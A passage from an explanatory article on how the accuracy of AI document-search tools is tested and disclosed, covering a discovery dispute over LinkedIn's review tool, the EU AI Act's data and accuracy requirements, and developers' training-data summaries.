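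Toal and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Paul, Weiss, advise that a party needs evidence that relevant material is missing before it can ask for such figures. Critics may well call this circular, because an elusion estimate is the most direct evidence of how many documents are missing, and only LinkedIn can see the excluded pool that contains them. The difficulty is worse because, under the theorem on sampling excluded cases, nothing in the documents the subscribers receive can guarantee a useful limit on what they didn't receive.

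The subscribers have other ways to find a deficiency. An email may mention a report that LinkedIn never handed over, six months of a manager's messages may be absent, or a former employee may have a copy of a missing document. But such clues would rarely reveal that the tool had failed to recognize a whole kind of conversation that no other document mentions.

The court also had a practical reason for caution. If every party could audit the other side's search on request, many lawsuits would turn into disputes about searching. That argument is stronger against reading terabytes of extra files than against handing over a few numbers. LinkedIn was already sampling each category, so it may have had most of what it needed for an elusion estimate. Toal and colleagues write that sampling and validation helped make LinkedIn's process defensible, but the subscribers had no right to see the results.

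The dispute also shows that demanding training data can achieve little when a tool uses a general language model. LinkedIn had no training documents of its own to show, and the data used to train aiR's underlying model belongs to that model's developer. Test results were the main evidence of accuracy that LinkedIn could have offered.

Even the elusion estimate might have covered only the documents that reached aiR. If the search strings caught 80% of the relevant documents and aiR found 88% of those, as it did in the Redgrave study, overall recall would be about 70%. A sample of aiR's rejections wouldn't include the 20% that the search strings missed.

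### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for both data and accuracy in systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in policing. Lawmakers have postponed the start of these requirements for such systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

Article 10 requires developers to use training, tuning and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and as free of errors and complete as possible for the system's intended purpose. They must also look for gaps in the data and take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system. Under Article 15, the system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and developers must state that level in the instructions for use.

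Article 13 also requires the instructions to give the system's intended purpose and known circumstances that could affect its accuracy. Where appropriate, they must include its performance on particular groups of people and relevant information about the training data. "Where appropriate" leaves developers a good deal of discretion, so a police force might get a useful account of which languages and age groups are missing from the data, or just a single paragraph.

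The duty also depends on the system's "intended purpose". The developer of a system sold to search office email can satisfy it with data representative of office email, even if that data includes nothing like the chats on a seized phone. Police who use the system on such a phone can't rely on the developer's compliance. The American committee calls this problem "function creep" and lists it among the reasons AI evidence can be unreliable.

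The Act's high-risk duties also leave out many searches. They would cover a police search for a face in recorded video, but probably not a law firm's document-review tool.

### What developers disclose today

A separate provision of the Act already requires developers of general language models to publish a summary of their training content. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 mentions thin coverage of Breton, so an investigator might label an extra sample of any Breton messages on a phone. But the summary's broad categories wouldn't suggest testing three-word messages or a particular slang.

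Publishing all the training data would not be enough by itself, because a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 50,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens. A search tool like the one for the OLMo models is more practical, but most developers of leading models don't offer one.

A company that builds a forensic tool on another company's model may not know much more about the model's training data than its customers do. It can still describe the data it added and the messages it tested the finished product on. A developer that keeps its training data secret could also say which languages and kinds of message the data include, what date they run to, and what it filtered out, without releasing any documents.
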